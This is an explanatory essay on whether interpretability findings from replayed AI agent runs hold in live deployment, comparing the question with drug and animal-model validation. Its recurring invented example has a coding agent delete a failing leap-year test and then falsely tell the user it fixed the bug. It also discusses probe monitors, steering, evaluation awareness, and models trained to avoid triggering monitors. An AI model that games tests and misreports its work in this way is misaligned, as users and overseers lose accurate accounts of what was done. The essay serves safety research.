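# Do interpretability findings from replayed agent runs hold in live deployment?

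## What is replayed when an agent is studied after the fact

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act. The model reads a description of a situation, chooses an action such as running a command, receives the result and chooses again. Interpretability research studies the numbers the model computes between reading its input and choosing its next word. Researchers usually cannot observe these numbers while an agent works, so to learn why it did something, they feed the record of the finished run back through the model and read or change the numbers then. This is commonly called replay. In a live run, the agent acts and its environment responds in real time. Deployment consists of live runs for real users or on real systems.

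Whether a finding from a replay holds in deployment depends largely on what the finding is about. A careful replay can recover the model's internal state at a given moment almost exactly, but it cannot, on its own, show what happens once the agent's actions change what the agent sees next. Most practical questions about agents eventually depend on that.

### The agent loop

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a "harness". The harness, which many researchers call a scaffold, is the software around the model that formats its context, runs its tools and manages its memory.

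*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The scaffold first assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools, a note about the working directory and the user's request. The model receives the prompt as a sequence of tokens (numbered words or pieces of words) and generates new tokens in reply. If the reply contains a tool call, the scaffold runs it, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of calling a tool. One request can involve hundreds of tool calls. Each new prompt normally repeats the previous one unchanged and adds new material at the end. When the context grows too long, the scaffold replaces the history with a shorter stand-in so that the run can continue, which is called context compaction.

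In an invented run, a user asks a coding agent to make a failing test pass in a calendar library. The agent runs the tests, and one about leap years fails. It opens the file with the date function, then the file with the test. It deletes the line that checks 29 February and runs the tests again. They all pass, and the agent tells the user that it has fixed the bug. The deletion needs explaining, and the natural place to look is the last token of the context before the model begins to write the deletion command. The prefix is everything in the context up to the point under study.

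### What a transformer computes at each token

The models in question are mostly decoder-only transformers. As *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) explains, such a model represents each token as a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer first mixes information across the sequence through attention, the only operation by which one token affects another, and then transforms each token's vector separately. The vector at a given layer and position is called an activation. Each layer adds to the previous vector, so $h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$, where $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is the layer's contribution. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. The software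 draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the context, and repeats the process.

Attention in these models is causal, meaning that each position draws on itself and on earlier positions and never on later ones. Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics...*, a treatment of language models in the terms of control theory, proves what follows from this. Append any token to a context of $n$ tokens, and every activation at the first $n$ positions stays as it was, in every layer:

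$$h_i^{(\ell)}(w_1,\dots,w_n,w_{n+1}) = h_i^{(\ell)}(w_1,\dots,w_n), \qquad i \le n.$$

Adding a token to the end of a sequence doesn't change the vectors at earlier positions in any layer. Before the first layer, each vector depends only on its own token and position, so the new token doesn't affect the earlier ones. Within a layer, only attention combines positions, and a mask sets its weight on every later position to exactly zero. So if the new token hasn't changed the earlier vectors going into a layer, it doesn't change them coming out, and the same argument applies to the next layer.

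The activation at a position thus depends only on the model's weights, the tokens up to that position, and how the hardware and software carry out the arithmetic. Whether the coding agent's shell is real or simulated can affect the model's activations only if it changes a token in the context.

This fact makes replay worth doing. In a live run, the model produces the agent's words one at a time, but it can process an existing text in a single pass; *InfoFlow KV* (2026) calls the two phases decoding and prefilling. By Pakniyat's result, both routes lead to the same activations. One pass over the leap-year transcript therefore gives the activations as they were just before the deletion, and the later report that all tests passed cannot affect them. In practice the activations are nearly the same rather than identical, because chips round numbers and do not always round them the same way. If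 compaction replaced part of the history midway through the run, the full transcript no longer matches what the model read, and the researcher needs the prompt that went into each call.

### Tools for reading and changing activations

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property from a model's activations. The simplest kind computes a score $s = w^\top h + b$ from an activation $h$, with $w$ and $b$ fitted to labelled examples. For the calendar case, these might be activations from just before the agent made an honest repair and from just before it deleted someone's test. Probing began as a way to diagnose what information a model's internals hold, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), and researchers have since adapted it for safety monitoring.

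A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that converts an activation $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $c$, most of them zero, and rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$ from that list. Training minimises $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|c\|_1$, which penalises poor reconstruction and the use of many entries at once. The entries are usually called features, and researchers name a feature by looking at which texts activate it.

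The other two tools write to the model. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. Van Duijn and colleagues illustrate it with a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, which leads the model to "Paris", and one about the Colosseum, which leads it to "Rome". The researcher runs the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one activation with its value from the Eiffel Tower run, and measures how much of the probability of "Paris" comes back:

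$$\text{effect} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{Colosseum}}}{P_{\text{Eiffel}} - P_{\text{Colosseum}}}$$

An effect near 1 means the copied activation was enough to restore the answer. Steering, a blunter method, pushes behaviour in some direction by adding a vector $v$ at some strength $\alpha$ to the activations during a run, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$.

### Ways of going back to a run

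Researchers can return to the leap-year run by several routes, which keep more or less of the original.

The method closest to the original run is to log the activations while the run is live, so that nothing has to be reconstructed. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source library for this and explains the obstacles. Engines that serve many users process pieces of many requests in one pass, and the assignment of rows to requests changes at every step, so the logging software has to work out each time which row belongs to which request. It also has to record the right quantity. In vLLM, a common engine, the obvious way of reading a Llama-type model yields the output of a sub-step instead of the residual stream, an error about as large as the signal. Khatri's library passed a test in which two engines had to give activations for the same prompt that matched to within one part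 in a thousand, but only on two tiny models with random weights. A logger may also lose data under load. With a deliberately slow probe and settings that favoured speed over completeness, about half of 1,008 activations went unprocessed. Live logs therefore need to be checked before they are used as the standard for judging a replay.

In a read-only replay, the researcher passes the recorded tokens through the model and generates nothing new. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, did this for agents that another agent had pressured to reveal a secret. Because the agents ran on commercial servers, Raghav obtained the activations by running every saved prompt once through the openly published weights of the same models and storing the internal state at the last token before each reply. This kind of replay needs a fidelity check, which tests whether it matches the live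 run in a respect the claim depends on. Raghav tested how well the replayed model predicted the replies the servers had actually sent. For Qwen3-32B, the actual token was among the replayed model's five most likely choices 99.8% of the time over the opening stretch of each reply. This is good evidence that the replay used the right model and prompts, but the criterion is lenient, and Raghav grants that it does not prove token-for-token identity with the provider's software.

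In resampling, the researcher cuts the record just before the deletion and lets the model continue from there, perhaps a hundred times. Since the software draws each token at random, some continuations will delete the check and others will repair the date function. The proportion that delete the check estimates how likely the deletion was, given the record up to that point, which a single recorded run can't show. Resampling one step requires only the model, but continuing past the first tool call also requires a restored copy of the repository, or a simulation of it, to return results to the agent.

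Resampling with edits changes the prefix before the model continues. The researcher might remove a user's remark that the release is due tonight, or insert a rule against touching test files, and compare how often the deletion occurs with and without the edit. This tests what causes the deletion while holding everything before the edit fixed, but the runs can diverge afterwards. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) removed the option that a web agent had chosen and let it continue. The edited and original runs agreed on the next action in only 28% of pairs.

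Researchers sometimes can't inspect the model that produced a run, so they feed the record to a different model whose internals they can read. The model being studied then did not write the agent's turns in its prefix. If it shows a strong "this is cheating" signal where the agent deleted the line, the finding is about how it represents another model's action. That finding may or may not apply to the model that deleted the line.

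In re-enactment, the researcher sets the record aside, builds a calendar library with the same bug, makes the same request and starts the agent from the beginning. Only the opening prompt has to recur, and the agent may never open the test file. Re-enactment is therefore furthest from the original run, but this order does not rank the methods by merit. A re-enacted run is itself live, so the agent again faces the consequences of everything it does.

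### What the recorded tokens leave out

The environment has its own state, which the agent's action changes. Aghzal and colleagues write this as $\mathcal{E}_{t+1} = f_{\text{env}}(\mathcal{E}_t, a_t)$, where the next state depends on the present state and the action $a_t$, and yields the next observation. This happens outside the transformer. Pakniyat models an agent as a system that switches between generating tokens and waiting for a tool, and treats the tool's result as a jump in the context that comes from outside. *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, an earlier position paper by Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, argues that the same computation in the model can therefore lead to different outcomes, depending on the environment's state when the action takes effect.

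Suppose the test file in the calendar library had been write-protected. The model's computation up to the deletion command would have been the same, unless something in the context revealed the protection. The command would have failed, the error message would have entered the context, and the agent might have gone back to the date function or looked for a way around the protection. A read-only replay of the original record includes neither path.

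The gap matters most when researchers change something. Suppose steering at the last token before the deletion makes the model favour repairing the function. The next item in the record is the test output that followed the deletion, so feeding it to the steered model would show the agent the result of an action it did not take. The researcher can stop there, with a finding about a single step, or supply a new observation from a working environment, in which case the study is no longer a replay of the recorded run.

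### Why researchers replay at all

Despite these limits, one reason to replay runs rather than study only live ones is that saving activations takes far more storage than saving text. GPT-2-small, which is tiny by current standards, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, so saving each layer's output takes 9,216 numbers per token. At four bytes each, that is about 37 kilobytes, while the token itself fits in two bytes. If researchers keep the text and recompute the activations when needed, they also don't have to decide in advance which layers to study.

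Recorded runs are also useful for studying rare behavior. If an agent deletes an inconvenient test once in several thousand runs, waiting for the next case with instruments ready is slow. A record lets different teams examine the same moment repeatedly, including with tools that did not exist when it happened. Replay is also safer, because replaying the tokens of a command that wiped a database does not run the command again, as long as no tool is connected.

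Privacy affects both live monitoring and replay. Khatri notes that activations and probe results derive from what users type, and recommends that operators disclose what they monitor and keep it no longer than necessary. For replay, researchers can use only records from staff or consenting users, or remove personal details, although removing any token changes the activations after it. Bolin mentions that some Codex customers choose to have OpenAI retain none of their data. OpenAI has no record of those runs to replay, so an archive of replayable runs is not a random sample of use.

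Production systems are mostly closed. Khatri notes that the extension points of common serving engines expose only the model's final output scores. Codex receives the model's reasoning as a short summary plus an encrypted block that only OpenAI's server can read, so the client's log lacks part of the context. Outsiders can often study a model's internals only by replaying runs through openly published weights.

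### Four kinds of claim

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort interpretability questions on a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Questions on the lowest rung are about associations (does A go together with B?), those on the middle rung are about interventions (does changing A change B?), and those on the top rung are about counterfactuals (in this particular case, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next. The group examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than their methods supported, which they attributed more to loose vocabulary than to wrong results. Agents raise two further questions that are not on the ladder, one about frequency and one about use.

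A claim about what the model represented at one moment is the easiest to support. An example is the claim that, just before a deletion, the activations carried the information that the user would object. Supporting it requires an accurate replay and a probe that measures what it is meant to measure. The claim does not depend on the agent loop, because it concerns only a moment before the action. But the finding is only an association, since, as Joshi and colleagues stress, a probe can decode a concept that the model does not use in its computation. The information may therefore have been present without affecting what the agent did.

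To find out what caused the deletion, researchers have to change something and watch the result. They can do this by patching, steering or editing the prefix, and a replay suits these methods because it holds the rest of the context fixed. An intervention that produces a repair shows one sufficient way of getting a repair, but other routes through the network may exist. Such experiments can test a claim about interventions, such as "this caused deletions to become more common across our prompts". Incident reports tend to need a counterfactual claim, such as "this is why the agent deleted the check on that day", which Joshi and colleagues regard as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

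Measuring how often something happens in use requires a count over a sample of deployment, or a good approximation to one. Even an accurate reading of a model's internals can't replace that count. Researchers typically choose runs for replay because something went wrong in them, so fifty such runs can't give a rate without the total number of runs they came from. Resampling gives a rate, but only for the prefix it starts from, and users' prefixes vary.

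The effect of an intervention in deployment is the hardest to establish. Suppose that steering prevented the deletion in 80 of 100 resampled continuations. In deployment, the same vector would be used in other repositories and under other instructions, and the agent would continue after the steered step, possibly towards a different shortcut. Statisticians call the question of when an effect carries over from one setting to another transportability, and Joshi and colleagues trace failures of model editing to unexamined assumptions about it. Accuracy on recorded data is a poor guide to an intervention's effect. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) points to a critic, a model that scores an agent's steps, with an AUROC of 0.94, meaning that it ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 94% of the time. Interventions based on its scores could still make the agent succeed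 less often. One reason is that false alarms accumulate over a run. If an alarm fires wrongly on 5% of harmless model calls and its errors are independent, it will interrupt 64% of harmless runs of twenty calls. A replay that scores calls one by one would show only the 5% rate.

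## What biology requires before a laboratory result is applied to a living body

Medicine has long faced a similar problem. Researchers test drugs in vitro (in laboratory vessels or cultured cells) or in animals because experiments on patients are slow, costly and sometimes dangerous. They must then decide how much of the result applies in vivo, in the living body. Drug regulators, psychopharmacologists and statisticians have each written down conditions for that step, and philosophers have asked whether anyone can justify it without already knowing how the drug acts in the living body.

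### When a test in a vessel can replace a test in people

An extended-release tablet releases its drug over many hours. Manufacturers check it by stirring tablets in liquid and measuring how much of the drug has dissolved at set times. The patient, however, depends on how much drug reaches the blood, and measuring that takes human volunteers. *Extended Release Oral Dosage Forms* (1997), a guidance document from the US Food and Drug Administration, explains when the dissolution test can substitute for the human study. A manufacturer that has shown that dissolution predicts blood levels, a relationship called an in vitro/in vivo correlation, can often change its factory or recipe without another human study.

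Correlations differ in how much of the blood curve they predict. A Level A correlation predicts the whole curve. To build one, analysts usually use blood measurements to estimate how fast the drug entered the body over time, then compare the result point by point with the dissolution curve. A Level B correlation compares only averages, such as the mean time the drug takes to dissolve and the mean time it stays in the body. The FDA considers Level B the least useful for regulation, because different blood curves can have similar means. A Level C correlation links one measure of dissolution, such as the percentage dissolved after four hours, to one property of the blood curve, such as its peak. A Level C correlation that uses several time points can be as useful as a Level A correlation.

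To correlate vessel results with results in people, a manufacturer normally needs to test at least two versions of the tablet with different release rates, and preferably three or more, in both settings. It then fits one relationship to all the versions. If each version needs its own rescaling of time before the curves match, there is no correlation. Identical tablets could not show whether the vessel test detects differences that also appear in the body.

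The agency then looks at prediction error, the gap between the predicted and observed values as a percentage of the observed one:

$$\text{PE} = 100 \times \frac{|\text{observed} - \text{predicted}|}{\text{observed}}$$

The error limits apply to the peak concentration and to the area under the concentration curve, which measures total exposure. For the versions of the drug used to build the correlation, the average error must be 10% or less, and no single version may exceed 15%. Errors of 3%, 5% and 17% would therefore fail, even though they average about 8%. A harder test uses a version that was not used to build the correlation. An error of up to 10% passes, 10–20% is inconclusive, and anything above 20% is generally inadequate. Manufacturers can usually skip this second test if the results for the original versions are good, but not for drugs with a narrow therapeutic index, where a small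 change in exposure can make a dose ineffective or harmful.

Even a good correlation has a limited scope. The FDA advises against using one to approve a version that releases the drug by a different mechanism, a dose outside the range that trials have shown to be safe and effective, or another company's product, even with the same release mechanism. The limits make sense because the method relies on dissolution, which is often the slowest step in absorption from extended-release tablets and so controls how fast the drug reaches the blood. If a new ingredient makes some other step matter, the old correlation no longer helps. Success has also varied across products and over time. The agency found nine correlations in 60 applications from 1982 to 1992, and nine in 12 applications from the year to October 1995.

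For agents, the equivalent of a Level B match would be a set of resampled runs in which some behaviour occurs at the same overall rate as in live runs, but under different circumstances. Suppose live agents delete inconvenient tests when a deadline is near, while resampled agents delete them when the test file is long. Both might do so in 5% of runs, but a remedy for deletions triggered by long test files would not prevent those triggered by deadlines.

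### Three kinds of validity in animal models

It is much harder to tell whether a rat has something like human depression than to measure a drug's concentration in blood. *The validity of animal models of depression* (Willner, 1984) assessed 18 animal models for three kinds of validity.

An animal model of depression has predictive validity if it identifies the treatments that work in patients, without missing effective ones or passing ineffective ones. It should do so for drugs of different chemical types, and drugs that are more potent in patients should also be more potent in the model. A model has face validity if it resembles depression in people. The animal should show several features specific to depression, and antidepressants should work mainly after repeated doses, as they do in people. Construct validity concerns the theory behind the model, specifically whether the animal's behaviour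 and the human symptom have a clear interpretation, correspond to each other, and have an established connection to depression. Willner found that five of the models could be assessed only for predictive validity, that seven could be assessed for predictive and face validity, and that six could potentially have all three.

One of the rejected models shows why good predictions can mislead. Many antidepressants strengthen the effects of amphetamine in animals, including faster lever-pressing for rewarding brain stimulation, which gave some reason to think the test resembled the disorder. But the older drugs did this through a mechanism unrelated to depression. They slowed the liver's breakdown of amphetamine, so more of it reached the brain. Many other kinds of drugs had the same effect, while the newer antidepressants mianserin and trazodone did not.

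A probe can succeed in the same way. If agents tend to delete tests late in long runs, a probe trained to detect deletions may track the length of the run instead. It would score well on similar recordings but miss a deletion in an agent's second step.

Researchers still disagree about which kind of validity matters most. Belzung and Lemoine (2011), in *Criteria of validity for animal models of psychiatric disorders*, cite one group that considers predictive validity crucial and another that considers construct validity much more important. Their own longer list includes mechanistic validity, which requires the same cognitive or biological mechanism to underlie the disorder in the animal and in humans. For replay studies, the kind of validity needed depends on the claim. An operator who only wants an alarm may be satisfied with a probe that predicts well on live runs, whatever it measures.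 A researcher who says that the agent "knew it was cheating" needs construct validity, because that claim is about what the measured quantity means.

### How a surrogate can improve while patients die

Clinical trials often use a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure, that can be measured sooner than the outcome that matters, such as deaths from heart disease. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed that a measurement counts as a surrogate only if a test for a treatment effect on it is also a valid test for an effect on the true outcome.

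Let $\lambda_T$ be the rate at which the true outcome, say death, occurs at time $t$. Let $S(t)$ be the patient's history on the surrogate up to then, and $x$ the treatment. Prentice's two working criteria are

$$\lambda_T(t; S(t), x) = \lambda_T(t; S(t)) \quad\text{and}\quad \lambda_T(t; S(t)) \neq \lambda_T(t).$$

The first means that patients with the same surrogate history die at the same rate whichever treatment they receive. The second means that the surrogate history carries some information about the death rate.

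The overall death rate under a treatment is an average of the death rates for the different surrogate histories, weighted by how common each history is under that treatment. By the first criterion, the treatment does not change the death rate for any given history. If it also does not change how common each history is, the average stays the same, so any treatment that affects the overall death rate must also affect the surrogate. Inferring a change in deaths from a change in the surrogate requires the second criterion and the further assumption that good and bad changes do not cancel exactly.

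The first criterion fails when a treatment affects the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate. A surrogate is therefore valid only for particular treatments. Prentice suggests that blood pressure might be a valid surrogate for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) note that the criteria are hard to verify and are equivalent to Prentice's definition only when the endpoints are binary.

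A well-known failure of a surrogate comes from cardiology. Heart attack survivors who have many extra heartbeats are more likely to die, and by the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed these beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested whether suppressing them improved survival (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1992). It randomised patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed, so the drugs were having the intended effect on the surrogate. According to Journal Watch (1991), 63 of 755 patients (8.3%) taking encainide or flecainide died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 (3.5%) taking a placebo. The investigators stopped both drugs early because of the deaths.

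Extra beats did predict death, so the second criterion was plausible. The drugs evidently affected survival in a way that the count of extra beats did not capture, but the investigators could not say how.

Probe scores invite the same mistake. Suppose a probe's score $s$ is high when the calendar agent is about to delete the leap-year check. If researchers steer by adding $\alpha v$ to the activation that the probe reads, the score becomes

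$$s' = s + \alpha\, w^\top v.$$

When $v$ points in the opposite direction to the probe's weights $w$, the score must fall by arithmetic alone, even if the agent keeps deleting tests as often as before.

Prentice's first criterion suggests a better test. Researchers can resample the run many times with and without steering, then compare how often steered and unsteered continuations with the same probe score delete the check. If the steered ones delete it more often, steering has changed the score without a matching change in behaviour, and the score cannot stand in for the behaviour. If the rates match, the result supports using the score with this kind of steering. A different intervention would need its own test.

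### The extrapolator's circle

All these criteria require some knowledge of the target. The FDA wants human data, predictive validity depends on knowing which drugs work in patients, and Prentice's criteria require records of both the surrogate and the true outcome. To show that a model system resembles the target, researchers therefore seem to need the knowledge they hoped to get from the model. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this difficulty the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008).

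Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, gives a simple example. Suppose an experiment in population A shows that X causes Y through Z, and researchers want to know whether X also causes Y in population B. They could check in B that X causes Z and that Z causes Y, but that would answer the question from B alone and make the experiment in A redundant.

One response is to assume that the two populations are alike until someone finds a difference. Trott points out in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, an essay on Steel's book, that extrapolation would then be easier to justify the less anyone knew about the two systems, because they would have found fewer differences.

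Steel's own answer is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the mechanism in detail in the model system, then compare it with the target only at the stages where the two are likely to differ significantly. A late stage that every effect must pass through is especially informative. If the effect reaches it in the target, earlier differences have not blocked the effect, and researchers don't need to examine each one.

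Trott's main example concerns aflatoxins, poisons made by moulds, which cause liver cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. People with more exposure to them had more liver cancer, but many of these people also had hepatitis B, another major cause, and giving people the toxin to test its effect would be unethical. Researchers compared the three species instead. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all of them. In the second phase, mice neutralised the toxin very effectively, while rats and humans did not. In living rats, a product of the toxin bound to DNA and led to a characteristic mutation, and the same mutation appeared in human cells in vitro. Researchers could therefore conclude that the rat was the better guide to humans without tracing the whole process in a human body.

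Trott also points out that some of these measurements compared human cells in a dish with cells in living rats, so a difference might have come from the dish and not the species. Testing rat cells in a dish as well would separate the two. Similarly, if researchers replay one model's run through a different model and the result differs from what they saw live, either the change of model or the switch from live run to replay could be responsible.

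### Testing Steel's answer

Steel's argument supports a fairly modest conclusion, that the cause promotes the effect in the target population. Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, a review of Steel's book, explains that the mechanism must not contain pathways that push the outcome in opposite directions and must be intact in at least some members of that population. The argument does not establish how strong the effect is, which someone deciding whether to deploy a safeguard often wants to know.

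Russo objects that even this leaves the mechanism open, because different mechanisms can produce the same probabilities. The objection matters more for interpretability than for toxicology, because interpretability researchers often make claims about the mechanism, while toxicologists mainly want to know whether people will get cancer. In an agent, the next-token probabilities are a bottleneck in Steel's sense, since the context affects the agent's actions only through them. At this stage, Raghav compared replayed predictions with the servers' actual replies. This is a good test of a claim about behaviour but a weaker test of a claim about activations, because a slightly altered copy of a model could favour the same tokens while computing them somewhat differently. A better test for activations is to compare them with those logged during a sample of live calls.

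Khosrowi raises a different problem with interventions that nobody has tried in the target population. In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten the toxin and some had developed cancer, so researchers were explaining past events. Policymakers usually want to predict the effect of something new. Suppose free bed nets reduce malaria in one region because people hang them over their beds. In another region, people might use them for fishing. If nobody there has ever received a net, researchers cannot tell from existing data what people would do with one, and handing out nets to find out amounts to running the trial. Researchers can still test parts of the mechanism, such as whether the insecticide kills local mosquitoes, but people's behaviour is harder to isolate.

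The same distinction applies to replay studies. When researchers ask why an agent deleted a test, the record contains both the possible cause and the deletion, so Steel's method suits the question well. When they predict that steering will prevent deletions in deployment, they have no live run with that steering to examine. They can test single steps on prefixes taken from real use, but these tests don't show how the agent will behave over the rest of a steered run, just as testing the local mosquitoes doesn't show what people will do with the nets.

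Some interventions also change the system they are applied to. Steel calls these structure-altering, and Trott repeats Steel's example of an irrigation project in a Malaysian village. The project allowed two rice crops a year and at first made villagers better off. But the faster schedule led landowners to rent harvesting machines instead of hiring workers, which cut poor villagers' wages and ended customs of mutual support. An accurate account of the village before the project would not have been enough to predict this. If a company trains its next model to avoid triggering a monitor, findings about how the monitor performed on the old model's recordings may not hold for the new model, for the same reason.

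Philosophers and medical researchers disagree about how well knowledge of mechanisms supports extrapolation. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* compares four strategies, using case studies from statin development, and argues that extrapolation is more reliable when a strategy establishes more directly that the mechanisms are similar. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, are more sceptical. They argue that researchers often understand mechanisms incompletely, and that what they learn under tightly controlled laboratory conditions does not always apply elsewhere.

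Drug regulation avoids much of this dispute because some of its evidence comes directly from the target, the human body. The manufacturer tests a few versions of a drug in people, checks the predictions against the results, and then relies on vessel tests for later versions within the same range. This is not circular, because the human tests cover only some of the cases. Similarly, agreement between paired live and replayed runs on a few kinds of task could support using replay alone on similar tasks. Steel's method would help decide which tasks count as similar.

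### From biological criteria to questions about replay

AI researchers have drawn parts of this parallel. Trott applies Steel's problem to research on language models, particularly their use as "model organisms" for human cognition. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) make a related point in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, without referring to biology. They say that controlled edits, observation in deployment and interpretability trade control against realism, and that an agent may behave differently under artificial edits than in deployment. Extending the biological criteria to replayed agent runs is an argument by analogy, and the table lists what the criteria would require.

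| Criterion in biology | Question about replay |
|---|---|
| Level A correlation | Does the replay match the live run step by step, or only on average? |
| External prediction error | How well does it predict live runs that played no part in setting it up? |
| Face validity | Does the agent behave in the replay as it does in use? |
| Predictive validity | Do changes that work in replay also work live, and do those that fail in replay fail live? |
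| Construct validity | Does the probe or feature mean the same thing in both settings? |
| Surrogate endpoint | Does the intervention affect behaviour in ways that the measured quantity misses? |
| Comparative process tracing | Where could the replay and the live run differ, and do they match there? |

Replay has some advantages over biology. A rat differs from a human, but a replay can use the same weights as the live agent, so much of the live agent's mechanism is present in the laboratory. Researchers can also copy the state of the run token for token. Doctors cannot return a patient to the moment before a dose and try a placebo instead, so clinical trials compare groups of people. With replay, a researcher can start a hundred continuations from one prefix with steering and a hundred without, and any systematic difference between them comes from the steering.

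Pharmacology's numerical limits on prediction error do not apply to agents. A 10% error in a drug's average exposure can be interpreted because pharmacologists know roughly how exposure relates to benefit and harm. Nobody has an equivalent scale for agents, and percentage errors are hard to interpret when failures are rare. If an agent deletes tests in one live run in 1,000 and the replay predicts one in 2,000, the prediction error is 50%, although the rates differ by only 0.05 percentage points. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a deletion does. The rule for drugs with a narrow therapeutic index transfers better. Where a small error could do serious harm, researchers should test their predictions on live runs they have not used before.

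Agents also differ from tablets because they partly choose their next conditions, so a small mismatch at one step can grow over a run. Unlike a cell culture, a language model may notice signs of a test and behave differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. An exact read-only replay adds no such signs, but researchers can introduce them by editing messages, simulating tool results or rebuilding the environment. If the original run took place in a test and the agent suspected this, even an exact replay will reproduce the suspicion.

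## Rebuilding the recorded state exactly

A replay can use the wrong weights, tokens or arithmetic without producing an error, because a model processes a slightly wrong prompt as readily as the right one. Researchers therefore need to rebuild the recorded state and check that it matches before they interpret anything.

Most of the evidence comes from engineers who train agents by reinforcement learning. In this training, an inference engine generates the agent's runs, and a separate program, the trainer, processes the recorded tokens again to compute the model's update. The trainer's pass is in effect a read-only replay. Engineers have closely measured mismatches between the two programs because such mismatches can ruin a training run.

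### What to save

The list below includes the chat template and adapters. The chat template is the code that turns messages into one text with markers for each speaker. Adapters are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour.

| Item to save | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Token ids going into and out of each model call | The saved text may turn into different tokens |
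| Chat template, with its version | Markers change, or whole passages disappear |
| System prompt and tool definitions | The model lacks rules or options it had live, and every later activation shifts |
| Hidden reasoning, and which calls had it in context | The replay shows the model too little or too much |
| Each compaction summary, and when it took effect | The model sees history it had lost |
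| Retrieved memory, as inserted | A new search may return different notes |
| Model checkpoint and adapters | The replay studies a different model |
| Number format of weights, activations and cache | Rounding differs from the live run |
| Steering vector, layer, strength and positions | The replay gives unsteered activations |
| Sampling settings | Resampling draws from the wrong distribution |
| Log-probabilities, some activations and expert choices | Researchers have no live values to check against |

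Some training systems already save much of this. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a server that records token ids, log-probabilities and expert choices together across all turns of a run. Ordinary agent logs usually hold less. According to *Polar* (2026), commercial interfaces may return text or parsed tool calls instead of the exact tokens and their probabilities. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, write that current testing frameworks offer limited support for replaying, or even logging, the random parts of an agent's run.

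### From text back to tokens

A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can often split the same text in several ways. In an example from *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), a model generates "having" as "h" and "aving", and the tokenizer later splits the saved word into "hav" and "ing". The text is the same, but the model now computes different vectors at those positions.

Decoding and re-encoding ordinary prose rarely changes its tokens. Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, tested this on answers from four models. In the worst setting, 5.2% of answers came back with different tokens, but the changed tokens never exceeded 0.08% of the total. A rare change can still matter. Dong and Qin cite earlier work in which a model refused an unsafe request under its usual tokenisation but answered it under an unusual one.

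Tool calls and chat templates cause more trouble because rebuilding them can change the text. In cases that Dong and Qin constructed, re-applying a chat template preserved the text of two out of six conversations, and rewriting tool calls from their parsed form preserved none of nine. These cases show that the problem exists, but not how often it occurs.

In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) describe a severe version of this problem, which they found while testing OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on a benchmark of software bugs. The model solved 42% of the tasks, although OpenAI had reported 62%. It occasionally generated a formatting marker in the wrong place, and the server parsed the marker as part of a tool's name. The scaffold then rejected the call, and in one run the model stopped trying to read a file as a result.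 After the group fixed the fault, the score rose to 64.64%.

Such a run is also easy to replay incorrectly. The model generated the misplaced marker as a single reserved token, but once the marker was in the saved text, the server encoded it as ordinary characters in later prompts. A researcher whose tokenizer recognises reserved markers would turn it back into the single token, so the replayed context would differ from the one the later calls received. Reloading a transcript can also add hidden formatting tags, which the next section discusses.

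### When the context changes between calls

Many scaffolds change earlier parts of the prompt as well as adding to the end. Models often write private reasoning before they act, and the software may remove it from later prompts. The server that Gupta and colleagues used dropped earlier reasoning whenever it rebuilt the conversation. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a report on training an agent to work in a Linux terminal, describes templates that remove reasoning from before the last user message. Because the scaffold in *T1* presented each tool result as a user message, such a template would remove the earlier reasoning after every step.

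Suppose that just before deleting the leap-year check, the calendar agent reasoned that the release was due tonight. That reasoning was in its context when it wrote the command but was gone one call later. If researchers replay the final transcript, they get activations for a deletion without the reasoning that led to it. If they restore all the reasoning from the run, the context contains earlier reasoning that the model could no longer see. The safe procedure is to replay each call from its own saved prompt, even though a run of a hundred calls then has a hundred contexts.

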